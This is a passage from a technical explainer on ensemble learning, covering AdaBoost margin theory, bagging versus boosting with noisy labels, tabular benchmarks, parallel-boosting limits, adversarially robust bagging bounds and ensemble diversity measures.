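An early bound by Freund and Schapire suggested that too many rounds would cause overfitting. Under this bound, the test error is at most the training error plus a term of order √(Td/n), where T is the number of rounds, d is the VC dimension of the class the members come from, and n is the number of training examples. This term grows with T because a larger ensemble can fit more accidental patterns in the training data.

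Schapire and colleagues ran bagging and AdaBoost with C4.5, a standard tree-growing algorithm, on the "letter" data, the same distorted capitals on which Breiman had tested bagging. A single tree had a test error of 13.8%. Bagging 1,000 trees reduced it to 6.6%, and AdaBoost with 1,000 trees reduced it to 3.1%. After five rounds, AdaBoost's training error was already zero and its test error was 8.4%. The next 995 trees more than halved the test error, although the training error could not fall any further. By then the ensemble contained over two million tree nodes.

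One possible explanation was that boosting, like bagging, averages away variance. In *Arcing Classifiers*, Breiman (1998) measured this on simulated data. On one two-class problem, variance accounted for 19.6 percentage points of a single tree's error, 5.0 points after bagging and 1.3 points after boosting. But Schapire and colleagues showed that variance reduction can't be the whole explanation, using stumps on another simulated problem whose ideal boundary is a sphere. A single stump had an error of 40.6%, bagged stumps 41.4% and boosted stumps 12.2%. By Breiman's definitions, boosting cut the bias from 32.3 to 2.7 points and raised the variance slightly, from 6.7 to 8.0.

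Their alternative explanation was based on margins. The margin of an example is the weighted share of votes for the correct label minus the largest share for a wrong one. It is 1 if every member is right, −1 if they all choose the same wrong label, and positive whenever the ensemble is right. In the ten-example case above, the margins are the final scores divided by the total member weight of 1.83, which gives 0.54, 0.29 and 0.18. Margins can still increase after the training error reaches zero, because the error depends only on how many margins are positive. On the letter data, 7.7% of the training examples had a margin below 0.5 after five rounds, and none did after 100.

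AdaBoost raises low margins because it weights each example in proportion to exp(−yF(x)), so the examples with the lowest margins always get the most weight. This partly comes from lowering high margins. In the experiments with C4.5, as many as half of the training examples had a margin of 1 after 1,000 rounds of bagging, whereas the highest margins under boosting stayed well below 1. Some members of the boosted ensembles therefore misclassified even the easiest examples.

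### Why large margins should help

The theory of Schapire and colleagues rests on the idea that a large ensemble with large margins is close to a small one. Suppose we draw 100 members at random, each with probability equal to its share of the total weight, and give them equal votes. If an example has a margin of 0.5, each drawn member is right with probability 0.75, and by a standard inequality the chance that the small committee fails to get a correct majority is less than one in 200,000. If the margin is ten times smaller, at 0.05, the same inequality guarantees almost nothing for 100 members, and the same assurance requires about 10,000, a hundred times as many.

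A small committee has less scope to fit accidents in the data, so its error on new inputs should be close to its training error. If the full ensemble nearly always agrees with such a committee, its test error should be low too, however many members it has. The resulting theorem says that, with high probability and for every threshold θ above zero,

test error ≤ share of training examples with margin at most θ + a term of order √(d/(θ²n)),

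leaving out logarithmic factors. The number of rounds doesn't appear. More rounds can lower the first term by raising margins, and they leave the second unchanged.

The theorem fits the general pattern of the letter results, but it is too loose to predict the actual error rates. Schapire and colleagues say that their bounds become meaningful only with tens of thousands of training examples, and that AdaBoost does much better in practice than the bounds suggest. Other causes could therefore explain much of the results.

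### Breiman's objection and the replies

Breiman (1999), in *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms*, tested the margin explanation by building an algorithm, arc-gv, that should have outperformed AdaBoost if the explanation were right. Arc-gv differs from AdaBoost only in how it weights the members, and is designed to make the smallest margin on the training set as large as possible. Breiman also proved a bound based on the smallest margin that was sharper than the earlier one. But arc-gv usually had a higher test error than AdaBoost, despite its higher margins, and Breiman concluded that the margin explanation "is not complete".

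Reyzin and Schapire (2006), in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, repeated the experiment with 500 trees of 16 leaves each and confirmed the result on all five of their data sets. Each cell in the table gives the AdaBoost figure first, then the arc-gv figure.

| Data set | Test error (%) | Smallest margin | Average tree depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.46 / 3.04 | 0.61 / 0.64 | 7.86 / 9.71 |
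| Ionosphere | 3.46 / 7.69 | 0.77 / 0.97 | 7.23 / 8.89 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.96 / 1.76 | 0.88 / 0.95 | 7.41 / 7.47 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 2.04 / 2.38 | 0.49 / 0.53 | 6.70 / 7.39 |
| Splice (DNA) | 3.18 / 3.45 | 0.42 / 0.46 | 6.67 / 7.12 |

Reyzin and Schapire replied that the comparison was unfair. Breiman had given both algorithms trees with the same number of leaves, but arc-gv's trees were deeper. Deeper trees come from a larger class, which raises the second term of the bound, and arc-gv's individual trees also had a larger gap between training and test error. When they used stumps, which can't differ in depth, arc-gv no longer had higher margins overall. On the breast cancer data, its average margin was 0.07, compared with 0.27 for AdaBoost. AdaBoost had the lower test error on four of the five data sets, as the theory would suggest.

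Tree depth explains some rows of the table less well than others. On the digits 1 and 7, the two algorithms' trees were almost equally deep, but arc-gv's error was nearly twice as high.

Gao and Zhou (2010), in *On the Doubt about Margin Explanation of Boosting*, answered the theoretical half of the objection. Breiman's sharper bound had suggested that if margins mattered at all, the smallest one mattered most. Gao and Zhou proved an even sharper bound that uses the whole distribution of margins. Leaving out constants, it is L + √(LA) + A, where L is the share of training examples with margin at most θ and A is a complexity term proportional to 1/θ².

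Suppose the smallest margin is 0.05 but 99% of the examples have margins above 0.5. If A is 0.001 at θ = 0.5, it is 0.1 at θ = 0.05, so a bound that uses only the smallest margin is about 10%. Setting θ to 0.5 and accepting the 1% of exceptions gives a bound of 0.01 + 0.003 + 0.001, or about 1.4%. An algorithm that lowers most of the margins to raise the smallest one can therefore make its guarantee worse.

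Martinez and Gray (2019), in *On the Insufficiency of the Large Margins Theory*, tested what happens when margins rise but the members stay the same. They took ensembles that AdaBoost had already trained and recalculated the members' weights so that no training example's margin fell. In one test on credit applications, every margin rose by at least 0.03, but the test error rose from 11.1% to 14.4%. In a test on the ionosphere data, the error fell from 6.6% to 5.7%. Across 20 data sets with trees of four leaves, most comparisons were ties. With 750 trees, the original weights did better on four data sets and the new ones on two. With 1,000 trees, the original weights did better on one and the new ones on six.

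These results support the paper's modest conclusion, that raising margins doesn't guarantee lower test error, better than they would support a stronger claim that margins are irrelevant. In the credit example, the reweighting also gave zero weight to 406 of the 500 trees. The margin bound doesn't depend on how many trees have nonzero weight, but that number could matter if boosting works partly by averaging.

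Wyner and colleagues argue that AdaBoost works much like a random forest. Large trees fit every training example, including those with wrong labels, but a wrong label affects predictions only in a small region around it. Averaging many such trees shrinks that region further. They show that a long run of AdaBoost can be written as a weighted sum of classifiers that each fit the training data perfectly, and they conjecture that this is why later rounds help. If they are right, large trees and many rounds should work best. Their account is consistent with the letter experiment, where five trees were enough to fit the training data perfectly. It explains less about stumps, where boosting helps mainly by reducing bias.

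### What the 2025 bounds settled

*Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets* (Larsen and Schalburg, 2025) proves an upper bound, based on margins, on the error that a voting classifier makes on new data when its members come from a finite class. Except possibly for enormous training sets, this bound matches the known lower bound up to a constant factor, so no proof that uses only the margins, the size of the class and the amount of data can do substantially better.

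Høgsgaard and Larsen (2025), in *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers*, came close to the same result for infinite classes with VC dimension d. Their bound implies that AdaBoost's test error is at most of order d ln(g²n/d)/(g²n), apart from a very slowly growing factor. With n = 1,000,000 examples, d = 10 and an edge g of 0.1, the logarithm is about 7. Earlier work had shown that the logarithm is sometimes unavoidable for AdaBoost but not for the best possible boosting algorithm. Høgsgaard and Larsen also proved that running AdaBoost on three separate training sets and taking a majority vote of the three ensembles removes the logarithm. The expected error is then within a constant factor of the optimum, as it is for the majority of three consistent classifiers.

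These theorems give an upper bound on the test error of an ensemble with given margins. Two ensembles with the same bound can have very different errors on real data, so the theorems are consistent with both Breiman's results and those of Martinez and Gray, and they don't show which of the rival explanations is right. Large margins are enough for low test error when there are enough data, but they are probably not the only reason AdaBoost works.

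### What simple weak learners can express

The general bounds depend on a class only through its VC dimension. *Boosting and the Expressive Power of Simple Weak Learners* (da Cunha, Larsen and Zou, 2026) examines what boosting can do with one particular class, such as stumps.

A vote of stumps can produce many patterns that a single stump can't. Suppose that three emails have increasing shares of dollar signs and that their labels are spam, genuine, spam. No single stump can produce this pattern, but three stumps can if one votes spam only for the first email, another only for the last, and the third for all three. Their majority is right on every email by two votes to one, so each email has a margin of 1/3. Votes of stumps can also produce more complicated patterns, but with smaller margins.

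The γ-VC dimension measures this richness. It is the size of the largest set of inputs such that, for any labels and any weighting of the inputs, some classifier in the class gets at least γ more weight right than wrong. (This γ is twice the edge g used above.) When γ = 1, it is the ordinary VC dimension. By a classic theorem of game theory, the condition also means that, for any labels, some weighted vote of these classifiers has a margin of at least γ on every input in the set. The paper proves that the γ-VC dimension determines how many examples boosting needs, up to constant factors in both that number and γ.

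With p features, the VC dimension of stumps grows only as log p, so the general limit on their γ-VC dimension is of order (log p)/γ². The true value is about √p/γ, up to logarithmic factors, as long as p is at most 1/γ². For the 57 spam features and γ = 0.01, ignoring constants, the general formula gives about 40,000 and the new one about 750, or 6,500 if we include the logarithm in the proved upper limit. Halving the edge therefore roughly doubles the data that boosted stumps need, rather than quadrupling it as the general formula implies. Using four times as many features also doubles the data needed, although it hardly changes the VC dimension.

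The algorithm that achieves this guarantee, BaggedAdaBoost, combines boosting with bagging. It draws a number of resamples that grows only with the logarithm of n, runs AdaBoost on each until every margin is large enough, and takes a majority vote of the resulting ensembles. Each voter is a complete boosted classifier, so its output is a prediction for the original task, unlike the output of a late tree in gradient boosting.

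## When is bagging better than boosting, and when worse?

Boosting can reduce bias as well as variance, so it should be more accurate than bagging with the same base learner. It usually is when the training labels are correct, but bagging is often more accurate when some are wrong. Bagging is also easier to speed up with extra computers, and the strongest recent theorems about resisting altered inputs concern bagging.

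### Accuracy with clean labels

Dietterich (1999), in *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees*, compared bagging with AdaBoost on 33 data sets. Each bagged ensemble had 200 C4.5 trees, and each AdaBoost ensemble had up to 100. AdaBoost had lower test error than bagging on 8 data sets and higher on 1, counting only statistically significant differences, and the other 24 were ties. Neither method did significantly worse than a single tree on any data set.

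A few of the error rates show how uneven the advantage was.

| Data set | One tree (%) | Bagging (%) | AdaBoost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar signals | 31.7 | 27.9 | 16.4 |
| Chess endgames | 18.9 | 14.6 | 10.3 |
| Distorted letters | 12.3 | 5.5 | 2.7 |
| Heart disease | 16.3 | 15.7 | 20.1 |
| Breast cancer recurrence | 26.6 | 26.9 | 31.8 |

On the two medical data sets, AdaBoost had a higher error than a single tree, but these data sets are too small to establish a difference of that size. The significance test Dietterich used for most of the data sets is also known to produce too many false positives, so his findings of no difference between methods are more reliable than his findings that one method beat another.

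Bagging is also weaker on large data sets. If a resample contains plenty of examples for every leaf of the original tree, C4.5 tends to grow nearly the same tree again, so voting gains little. Dietterich also tested trees that chose each split at random from the 20 best candidates, which keeps the trees different however much data there is. They clearly beat bagging on five data sets, all with many training examples. Random forests also randomise their splits, so this problem should affect them less than plain bagging.

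### What wrong labels do

In a second experiment, Dietterich randomly changed 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels in nine of the data sets. Each cell below gives wins, losses and ties for the method named first.

| Wrong labels | Bagging against AdaBoost | AdaBoost against one tree | Bagging against one tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0–5–4 | 6–0–3 | 4–0–5 |
| 5% | 5–1–3 | 3–3–3 | 6–0–3 |
| 10% | 6–1–2 | 2–3–4 | 5–0–4 |
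| 20% | 6–0–3 | 3–6–0 | 7–0–2 |

With clean labels, AdaBoost beat bagging on five of the nine data sets and never lost. With 20% of the labels wrong, bagging won on six and never lost, and AdaBoost did worse than a single tree on six of the nine. Most of the reversal had already happened with 5% wrong. Dietterich picked these data sets because at least two of his methods had differed significantly on them, so the counts overstate how often the choice matters on a typical data set, but that selection can't explain why the winner changed.

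The cause is AdaBoost's weighting of examples. A good member gives a mislabelled email its true label, which the algorithm counts as a mistake, so the email gains weight. After each round, the latest member's mistakes always carry half of the total weight. If a member gave every example its true label, the mislabelled examples alone would therefore carry that half. Dietterich observed almost this on a medical data set of 2,800 examples. The 560 with wrong labels soon held half of the weight, which gave each of them four times the weight of a correctly labelled example. Later members were therefore fitted in large part to random labels, and many were wrong about 45% of the time.

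Bagging does not give mislabelled examples extra weight. Each resample omits about 37% of them, chosen afresh each time, so a wrong label distorts only some of the trees. Dietterich found that bagged trees became more diverse as he added noise. He suggested that these omissions were the reason, but said he had not tested this explanation. The diversity of his randomised trees, which he trained on the full data set, hardly changed.

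### A theorem about random label noise

Philip Long and Rocco Servedio proved in 2008 that random label noise can defeat a whole family of boosting algorithms. These algorithms add members one at a time to reduce the total of a loss φ(yF(x)) over the training examples, where F(x) is the weighted vote. The loss must be convex and smooth, never increase as yF(x) increases, have a negative slope at zero and approach zero as yF(x) grows. AdaBoost's exponential loss and the logistic loss common in gradient boosting both meet these conditions.

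For any such loss and any noise rate strictly between zero and one half, there is a simple data set that the booster learns perfectly from clean labels. But if each label flips independently at that rate, the booster's final classifier is wrong on half of the examples. Neither stopping early nor limiting the total weight of the members helps.

Their construction needs only four examples and two rules. Suppose the examples are four emails, all spam, and each rule gives each email a graded vote between −1 and 1.

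| Email | Vote of rule A | Vote of rule B | Final score with 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.27 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.04 |

Rule A alone labels all four emails correctly. Suppose the training set holds ten copies of each email, with one copy of each wrongly labelled genuine. The exponential loss is then lowest when rule A has a weight of about 1.27 and rule B about 2.01, and these weights let emails 3 and 4 through. Rule A votes so strongly on email 1 that a large weight would make the loss on its mislabelled copy enormous. With a smaller weight, rule A has little influence on the other emails, where its votes are weak, and rule B outvotes it on emails 3 and 4. Without the wrong labels, rule A's weight could grow until all four scores were positive.

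The theorem shows that no convex loss of this kind guarantees protection in the worst case, but a real data set need not resemble the four emails. Yishay Mansour, Richard Nock and Robert Williamson later showed that boosting with a convex loss can cope even with the four emails if it builds a richer model, such as a decision tree, instead of a weighted sum of the two rules.

### Remedies for noisy labels

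Most remedies limit how much influence a single example can gain. The simplest is to change the loss. Under the exponential loss, an example with yF(x) = −3 has about 20 times the weight of one with yF(x) = 0. Under the logistic loss, no example can have more than twice the weight of one with yF(x) = 0. Long and Servedio's theorem still covers the logistic loss, so changing the loss reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Servedio's SmoothBoost (2003) caps the weights, so no small group of examples can dominate a round.

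The theorem doesn't apply to Yoav Freund's BrownBoost (2001), because its loss isn't convex. BrownBoost gives little weight to examples that the ensemble keeps getting wrong, on the assumption that their labels are probably mistaken. But the user must decide in advance roughly how much error to accept, and a genuine but rare kind of spam may look just like a labelling mistake. Other boosters arrange their members in a branching structure that sends different inputs to different members. Some of these provably reach high accuracy despite random label noise.

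You can also find and correct suspect labels before training, or use bagging. Bagging is the safer choice when nobody has checked the labels, since it beat a single tree at every noise level Dietterich tried.

### How the two compare on tabular data today

Spam features, medical records and credit applications are all tabular data, with a row for each example and a column for each feature. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a continuously updated benchmark for such data. It contains 51 data sets, hand-picked from 1,053, and ranks models by Elo, the rating system used in chess. A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000, and a 400-point lead corresponds to winning about 91% of comparisons.

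The table shows the ratings in the 2025 paper and on 10 June 2026, as copied from the official leaderboard in Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*. Except where noted, each model's settings were tuned, and its final prediction combined several versions of the model.

| Model | Type | 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | bagging | 1,201 | 1,171 |
| XGBoost | boosted trees | 1,446 | 1,375 |
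| CatBoost | boosted trees | 1,489 | 1,417 |
| LightGBM | boosted trees | 1,532 | 1,433 |
| RealMLP | neural network | 1,569 | 1,513 |
| TabPFN (version 2, then version 3 untuned) | foundation model | 1,414 | 1,673 |
| AutoGluon 1.5 | mixed ensemble | – | 1,695 |

Ratings depend on which other models take part, so only the gaps within a column are meaningful. In the June column, LightGBM should beat the random forest in about 82% of comparisons. This agrees with Dietterich's result on clean labels, but part of the boosted models' accuracy comes from the kind of averaging that bagging does. By default, TabArena trains eight copies of a model, each on seven-eighths of the training data, and averages their predictions.

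Both kinds of tree ensemble now trail tabular foundation models. These are large neural networks already trained on a huge number of tables, usually synthetic ones. They read the labelled rows of a new table and predict the missing labels without further training. In 2025 TabPFN had a low rating because it could handle only small tables, and TabArena gave it the score of a default random forest on the rest. By October 2026 the foundation model TabFM was 400 points ahead of the best boosted entry in a comparison of 37 methods in *Thinking in Depth* (2026). On 16 November the leaderboard had 109 entries. According to *Seldon TFM family* (Neuralk-AI Research Team, 2026), the twelve best for both classification and regression all ran with default settings.

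Mixed ensembles have lost their lead too. In 2025, an ensemble of every model in TabArena was more accurate than any one of them, and Erickson and colleagues concluded that arguing over trees or neural networks mattered less than finding models that work well together. AutoGluon is built on that principle, and its recent versions include foundation models. Yet *TabFM* (2026) reports winning 72% of test splits against AutoGluon 1.5, and the strongest model in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) won 79% or 82% against version 1.6, depending on AutoGluon's settings. The new models still use averaging internally, however. Seldon's classifier, for example, combines eight predictions made from differently transformed copies of the table.

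Trees keep some advantages. In June, *Beyond IID* (2026) compared 11 models on 142 data sets, including harder cases than TabArena's. Tuned trees and ordinary neural networks did better than foundation models on tables with more than 100,000 training rows and on grouped data, where the test rows come from sources absent from the training set, as when a spam filter is used on mail from new senders. Newer models have since narrowed the gap, at least for predicting numbers. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the end of October, foundation models including Kumo, TabPFN-3.5 and Causilo led on the benchmark's 44 regression data sets.

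In *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*, Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026) searched the TabArena results for a way to tell in advance which kind of model suits a given table, using hundreds of measurements of each data set. None of the measurements reliably explained when neural networks beat trees. One was associated with the gap between foundation models and other models, but it didn't help to predict the winner on a new data set. With only 51 data sets, a real pattern could easily go unnoticed. For now, the practical advice is to try several kinds of model and compare them on held-out data.

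### Training time and parallel computing

In the 2025 TabArena tests, a random forest with default settings took a median of 0.43 seconds to train per 1,000 examples, compared with 1.9 to 2.0 for XGBoost and LightGBM and 6.8 for CatBoost. Tuning takes much longer and nearly erases the forest's relative speed advantage over LightGBM (373 seconds versus 417).

The larger difference appears when many computers are available. A hundred machines can grow a hundred bagged trees in the time it takes to grow one. Boosting has to train its members in order, because it can't choose the weights for round 2 until it knows which examples the first member got wrong. Software such as XGBoost can share the work only within a round, for instance by searching different features for the best split at the same time.

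Amin Karbasi and Kasper Green Larsen proved that training many members at once in each round, on many different weightings, doesn't in general let boosting get by with far fewer rounds. According to the summary in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026), a large cut in the number of rounds can require exponentially more calls to the weak learner. This is because the useful weightings depend on mistakes that the booster hasn't yet seen. An unhelpful weak learner can respond to almost every weighting guessed in advance with a classifier that reveals nothing new, so the booster has to try an enormous number of guesses.

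With a weak learner of edge g, AdaBoost needs on the order of 1/g² rounds, ignoring a logarithmic factor. Karbasi and Larsen's bound left open whether about 1/g rounds could be enough without much extra work. Xin Lyu, Hongxun Wu and Junzhao Yang proved that going substantially below 1/g² rounds multiplies the work by a factor exponential in the VC dimension d. They also found an algorithm that uses about t times fewer rounds than AdaBoost, with extra work that grows exponentially with d × t². Arthur da Cunha, Mikael Møller Høgsgaard and Larsen then proved upper and lower bounds that match over the whole range of trade-offs between rounds and work, up to logarithmic factors.

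All of these results treat the weak learner as a black box that only has to beat chance. A booster that exploits the structure of a particular learner might do better. But a general-purpose method can't have boosting's guarantee and also train all its models in parallel, as bagging does.

### Inputs that an attacker has altered

Neither bagging nor boosting makes ordinary trees hard to fool. Alex Kantchelian, Doug Tygar and Anthony Joseph showed in 2016 how to compute the smallest change to an input that reverses a tree ensemble's prediction. Very small changes to images of handwritten digits reversed the predictions of both random forests and gradient-boosted trees. Defenders therefore have to account for altered inputs when they train the model.

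Theorists describe the attacker by a set U(x) of all the altered versions of an input x that the attacker could use instead. For a spam filter, U(x) might contain all emails that differ from x by at most five words. A classifier's robust error is the share of inputs for which it mislabels at least one version in U(x). Robust training searches a given class for the classifier with the lowest robust error on the training set. The usual approximation for neural networks is adversarial training, which repeatedly alters the training examples so that the current model mislabels them, then trains on the results.

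A single robustly trained classifier can still fail on new inputs. In 2019, Omar Montasser, Steve Hanneke and Nathan Srebro proved that for some classes with a VC dimension of 1, no method that outputs one classifier from the class can guarantee a low robust error, however much data it has. They also gave a method based on boosting that succeeds for every class with a finite VC dimension d. Their bound on the data this method needs is proportional to d × d*, ignoring logarithms, where d* is the dual VC dimension, the size of the largest set of classifiers whose outputs can take every possible pattern as the input varies. The dual VC dimension can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1, which is 2,047 for d = 10, so the bound can grow exponentially with d.

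In August 2026, Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, replaced that method with bagging. The algorithm draws resamples from initial portions of the training set, with the length of each portion chosen at random, applies robust training to each resample and takes a majority vote. If some classifier in the class has a robust error of zero, then with probability at least 1 − δ the robust error of the vote is at most a constant times

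(d + log(1/δ)) / n.

This is the same rate that ordinary bagging achieves without an attacker, and it holds even if the attacker knows every member of the ensemble.

A small example shows why voting helps so much. Suppose an attacker can alter an email in 100 ways, and each of 100 members is fooled by exactly one alteration, different for each member. Every member has a robust error of 100% on this email. Yet each alteration fools only one member, so the vote is right by 99 to 1 whichever alteration the attacker chooses.

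The proof shows that robustly trained members rarely err on the same altered input. It first fixes one altered version of every possible input, before any training. Robust training covers all the versions in U(x), so the members make no mistakes on the chosen versions of their training examples. On the chosen versions they therefore behave like ordinary consistent classifiers, and the argument behind the majority of three applies. Averaged over inputs, the chance that two independently trained members both err is at most of order d/n. This holds for any choice made in advance, including the version of each input that fools the largest share of all the members that training could produce. An alteration that fools the majority vote must fool at least half of these possible members, so two random members would both err on it at least a quarter of the time. Inputs with such an alteration must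 therefore be rare. The rest of the proof extends this result from independent training sets to resamples of one set.

Montasser's algorithm needs a number of resamples of order d* + log(1/δ), and he proved that the dependence on d* is unavoidable. For every d there are classes with d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 for which any method that runs robust training fewer than d* times has, on some problem, a robust error above 20% with probability at least one third, even with unlimited training examples. This happens because fewer than d* trained classifiers can leave a pair of inputs with opposite labels that none of them can tell apart, so no combination of their outputs can either. Three classifiers are enough when nobody alters the inputs, but an attacker can raise the required number to thousands. For many natural classes d* is much smaller, and for linear classifiers it is about the same as d.

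Hanneke and Shaeiri reached the same rate independently and published in September. Their version, binomial bagging, keeps each training example with probability one half instead of drawing a resample. A robustly trained member can be fooled on a training example only if its training subset omitted that example. A member with many such errors must therefore have omitted many particular examples, which few subsets do, and a class with VC dimension d allows only a limited number of error patterns. So if we leave out each training example in turn and train on the rest, the vote over all subsets is vulnerable on at most 60d of the left-out examples. With d = 10 and 100,000 examples, the bound is 0.6%.

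They also extended the result to the more realistic case where no classifier in the class is robustly perfect. If the best one has a robust error of R, their method's robust error exceeds R by at most a constant times

√(R(d + log(1/δ))/n) + (d + log(1/δ))/n.

Montasser's bound for this case has extra logarithmic factors. The new bound is the best possible up to a constant factor and is the same as for ordinary learning, so in the worst case, learning to resist an attacker requires at most a constant factor more data. The achievable error R may still be much higher with an attacker.

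These theorems assume that the defender knows U(x), so a filter trained against five changed words has no guarantee against six. They also assume that the unaltered inputs come from the same source as the training data, that there are only two labels, and that robust training finds the true optimum on every resample. Adversarial training of a neural network only approximates that optimum. An ordinary random forest has no guarantee at all, because its trees weren't trained on altered emails. The results also don't prove that boosting is less robust than bagging, since the exponential figure is only an upper limit on the data one boosting method needs. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether bagging adversarially trained networks would make them more robust in practice.

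### Combining the two

The simplest way to combine bagging and boosting is to use random samples inside boosting. AdaBoost, for example, can train on weighted resamples or use the weights directly, and Dietterich notes that both work well. Jerome Friedman's stochastic gradient boosting (2002) fits each new tree to a random part of the training set, typically half. XGBoost and LightGBM offer this too, along with random subsets of the features. Sampling makes the trees less alike and reduces the computation per round, but the rounds must still run in order.

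Another approach is to bag whole boosted ensembles. Geoffrey Webb's MultiBoosting (2000) divides the members into several groups, restarts AdaBoost with fresh random weights for each group and combines all the members at the end. Across a large collection of data sets, its error was lower than AdaBoost's more often than it was higher. BaggedAdaBoost, described earlier, also bags boosted ensembles. The runs can be done on separate computers, which recovers some of the speed that boosting loses, although no run can finish faster than a single AdaBoost would.

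Bagging boosted ensembles probably helps only partly with wrong labels. If 20% of the labels are wrong, about 20% of the labels in each resample are wrong too, and each run of AdaBoost will still concentrate on the wrong ones. But the runs will concentrate on somewhat different wrong labels, so the vote should cancel some of the damage.

Montasser combines the methods in the opposite order for data that no classifier can label perfectly under every permitted alteration. His algorithm first finds the largest part of the training set that some classifier in the class can label correctly under all those alterations. It then runs boosting on that part, with a small bagged ensemble as the weak learner, so the final prediction is a majority vote of majority votes.

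## How is disagreement measured, and does it mean the same in a boosted model?

Diversity is a property of an ensemble over a whole set of inputs, while disagreement concerns a single input. A common measure of diversity is the share of inputs on which two members give different labels, averaged over all pairs of members. Suppose two filters, each made of five trees, classify 900 emails. In the first filter, the trees split four to one on every email, so 4 of the 10 pairs differ each time. In the second, the trees are unanimous on 300 emails and split three to two on the other 600, where 6 of the 10 pairs differ. Both filters have a diversity of 0.4, but only the second can give a useful warning, because disagreement in the first is the same on every email.

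Researchers have proposed dozens of diversity measures, mostly hoping to predict how accurate an ensemble will be. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) reviews this work, including a 2003 comparison by Ludmila Kuncheva and Christopher Whitaker in which no measure was more successful than the others. Some measures use the true labels, for instance to count how often two members make the same mistake. Those measures can't provide a warning about a new email, because nobody knows its true label.

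### The ambiguity decomposition

For numerical predictions, the equation that explains why averaging helps also holds when the members have different weights. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived this version. Let member i predict f_i with weight w_i, where the weights are positive and add up to 1. The ensemble's prediction F is the weighted average of the f_i, and y is the true value. The derivation is the same as before, with a weighted average in place of each plain one, and it gives

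(y − F)² = weighted average of (y − f_i)² − weighted average of (f_i − F)².

The last term is the spread, which Krogh and Vedelsby call the ambiguity.

Suppose three members predict that an email will take 8, 12 and 16 minutes to answer, with weights of ½, ¼ and ¼. The ensemble predicts 11 minutes. If the true time is 10 minutes, the members' squared errors are 4, 4 and 36, with a weighted average of 12. Their squared distances from the ensemble's prediction are 9, 1 and 25, and the weighted average of these, the ambiguity, is 11. The ensemble's squared error is 12 − 11 = 1.

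Since the ensemble's squared error can't be negative, the members' average error is always at least as large as the ambiguity. In the example, that average error must be at least 11 whatever the true time is. Strong disagreement therefore proves that some members are badly wrong, but the ensemble may still be accurate.

Low ambiguity guarantees even less, as Krogh and Vedelsby point out, because members can agree and all be wrong. But there is reason to expect ambiguity to rise away from the training data. Members that fit the same training examples closely must nearly agree on them, so they are unlikely to disagree strongly nearby, but nothing forces them to agree further away. The exception is an ensemble with high bias, whose members are so similar that they agree even far from the training data.

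Krogh and Vedelsby tested whether ambiguity reveals gaps in what an ensemble has learned. They trained five small neural networks on a square wave, which jumps between two values, starting with one example and adding others one at a time. In one version, they added the input with the highest ambiguity among 800 random candidates. In the other, they added a random input. Choosing by ambiguity led to significantly lower error and less variation between runs. This is encouraging, but the problem had only one input variable and no noise.

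### Why more diversity is not always better

Krogh and Vedelsby wrote that they wanted the networks to disagree. According to the decomposition, more disagreement helps only if the ambiguity rises by more than the members' average error. A method that raises the ambiguity by 5 and the average error by 8 raises the ensemble's error by 3.

Wood and colleagues extended the decomposition in two ways. They averaged it over all the training sets that might have been drawn, and they proved that it holds for many other losses besides the squared error:

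expected loss = noise + average bias + average variance − diversity.

Here, diversity is the expected ambiguity. The formula applies to any loss that splits neatly into noise, bias and variance, including the cross-entropy, which is the usual loss for predicted probabilities. (For a single example it is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true label.)

The theory also requires the ensemble to combine its predictions in a way that suits the loss. This is the ordinary mean for squared error and a normalised geometric mean for cross-entropy. With two labels, the normalised geometric mean is equivalent to averaging the log-odds. If two members give an email a 70% and a 97% chance of being spam, their log-odds are 0.85 and 3.48. The average is 2.16, or a probability of 89.7%, compared with 83.5% for the ordinary mean. Many ensembles use the ordinary mean even with cross-entropy.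 Their cross-entropy still can't be higher than the members' average, but the size of the gain then depends on the true label as well as on the members' predictions.

Majority votes lack even that guarantee. Suppose five trees split three to two on this email. If the majority is right, voting cuts the error from the trees' average of 40% to zero. If the majority is wrong, voting raises it from 60% to 100%. The same split can therefore mean a gain or a loss of 40 percentage points. Wood and colleagues proved that when each prediction counts as either right or wrong, no formula based on the predictions alone can give the gain from combining them, whatever method is used.

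In their experiments, they bagged regression trees of fixed depth on housing data and increased the number of trees. The average bias and variance stayed constant while the diversity rose, so diversity accounted for all of the improvement. The rise follows from the variance formula for bagging. If each member has variance s² and any two have correlation r, the expected spread among B members is (1 − 1/B)(1 − r)s². Two members therefore show half of the spread that a very large ensemble would, and ten members show 90%.

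In another experiment, Wood and colleagues bagged neural networks that read handwritten digits. Networks with 20 hidden units were much more diverse than networks with 100, but the ensemble of larger networks had lower loss because its members had much lower bias and variance. Wood and colleagues also compared random forests with plain bagging and found that the forests' trees were more diverse. Forests with few trees did worse than bagged ensembles of the same size, but larger forests did better because of their extra diversity. Wood and colleagues conclude that designers should treat diversity as one side of a trade-off instead of maximising it.

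Diversity measured on ordinary inputs also calls for caution when disagreement is used as a warning, because it means the ensemble's members disagree on those inputs, which causes false alarms.

### Scores based on votes

The simplest score for one input is the vote share v, the fraction of members that choose a particular label. A vote share near 0 or 1 means agreement and one near 0.5 means disagreement. Smutz and Stavrou, in *When a Tree Falls*, turn this into an agreement score,

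A = |v − 0.5| × 2,

which they use to flag possible attacks on malware detectors. It is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector returns "uncertain" whenever between 25% and 75% of the trees vote for malware.

Vote entropy measures the same thing in bits. For two labels it is

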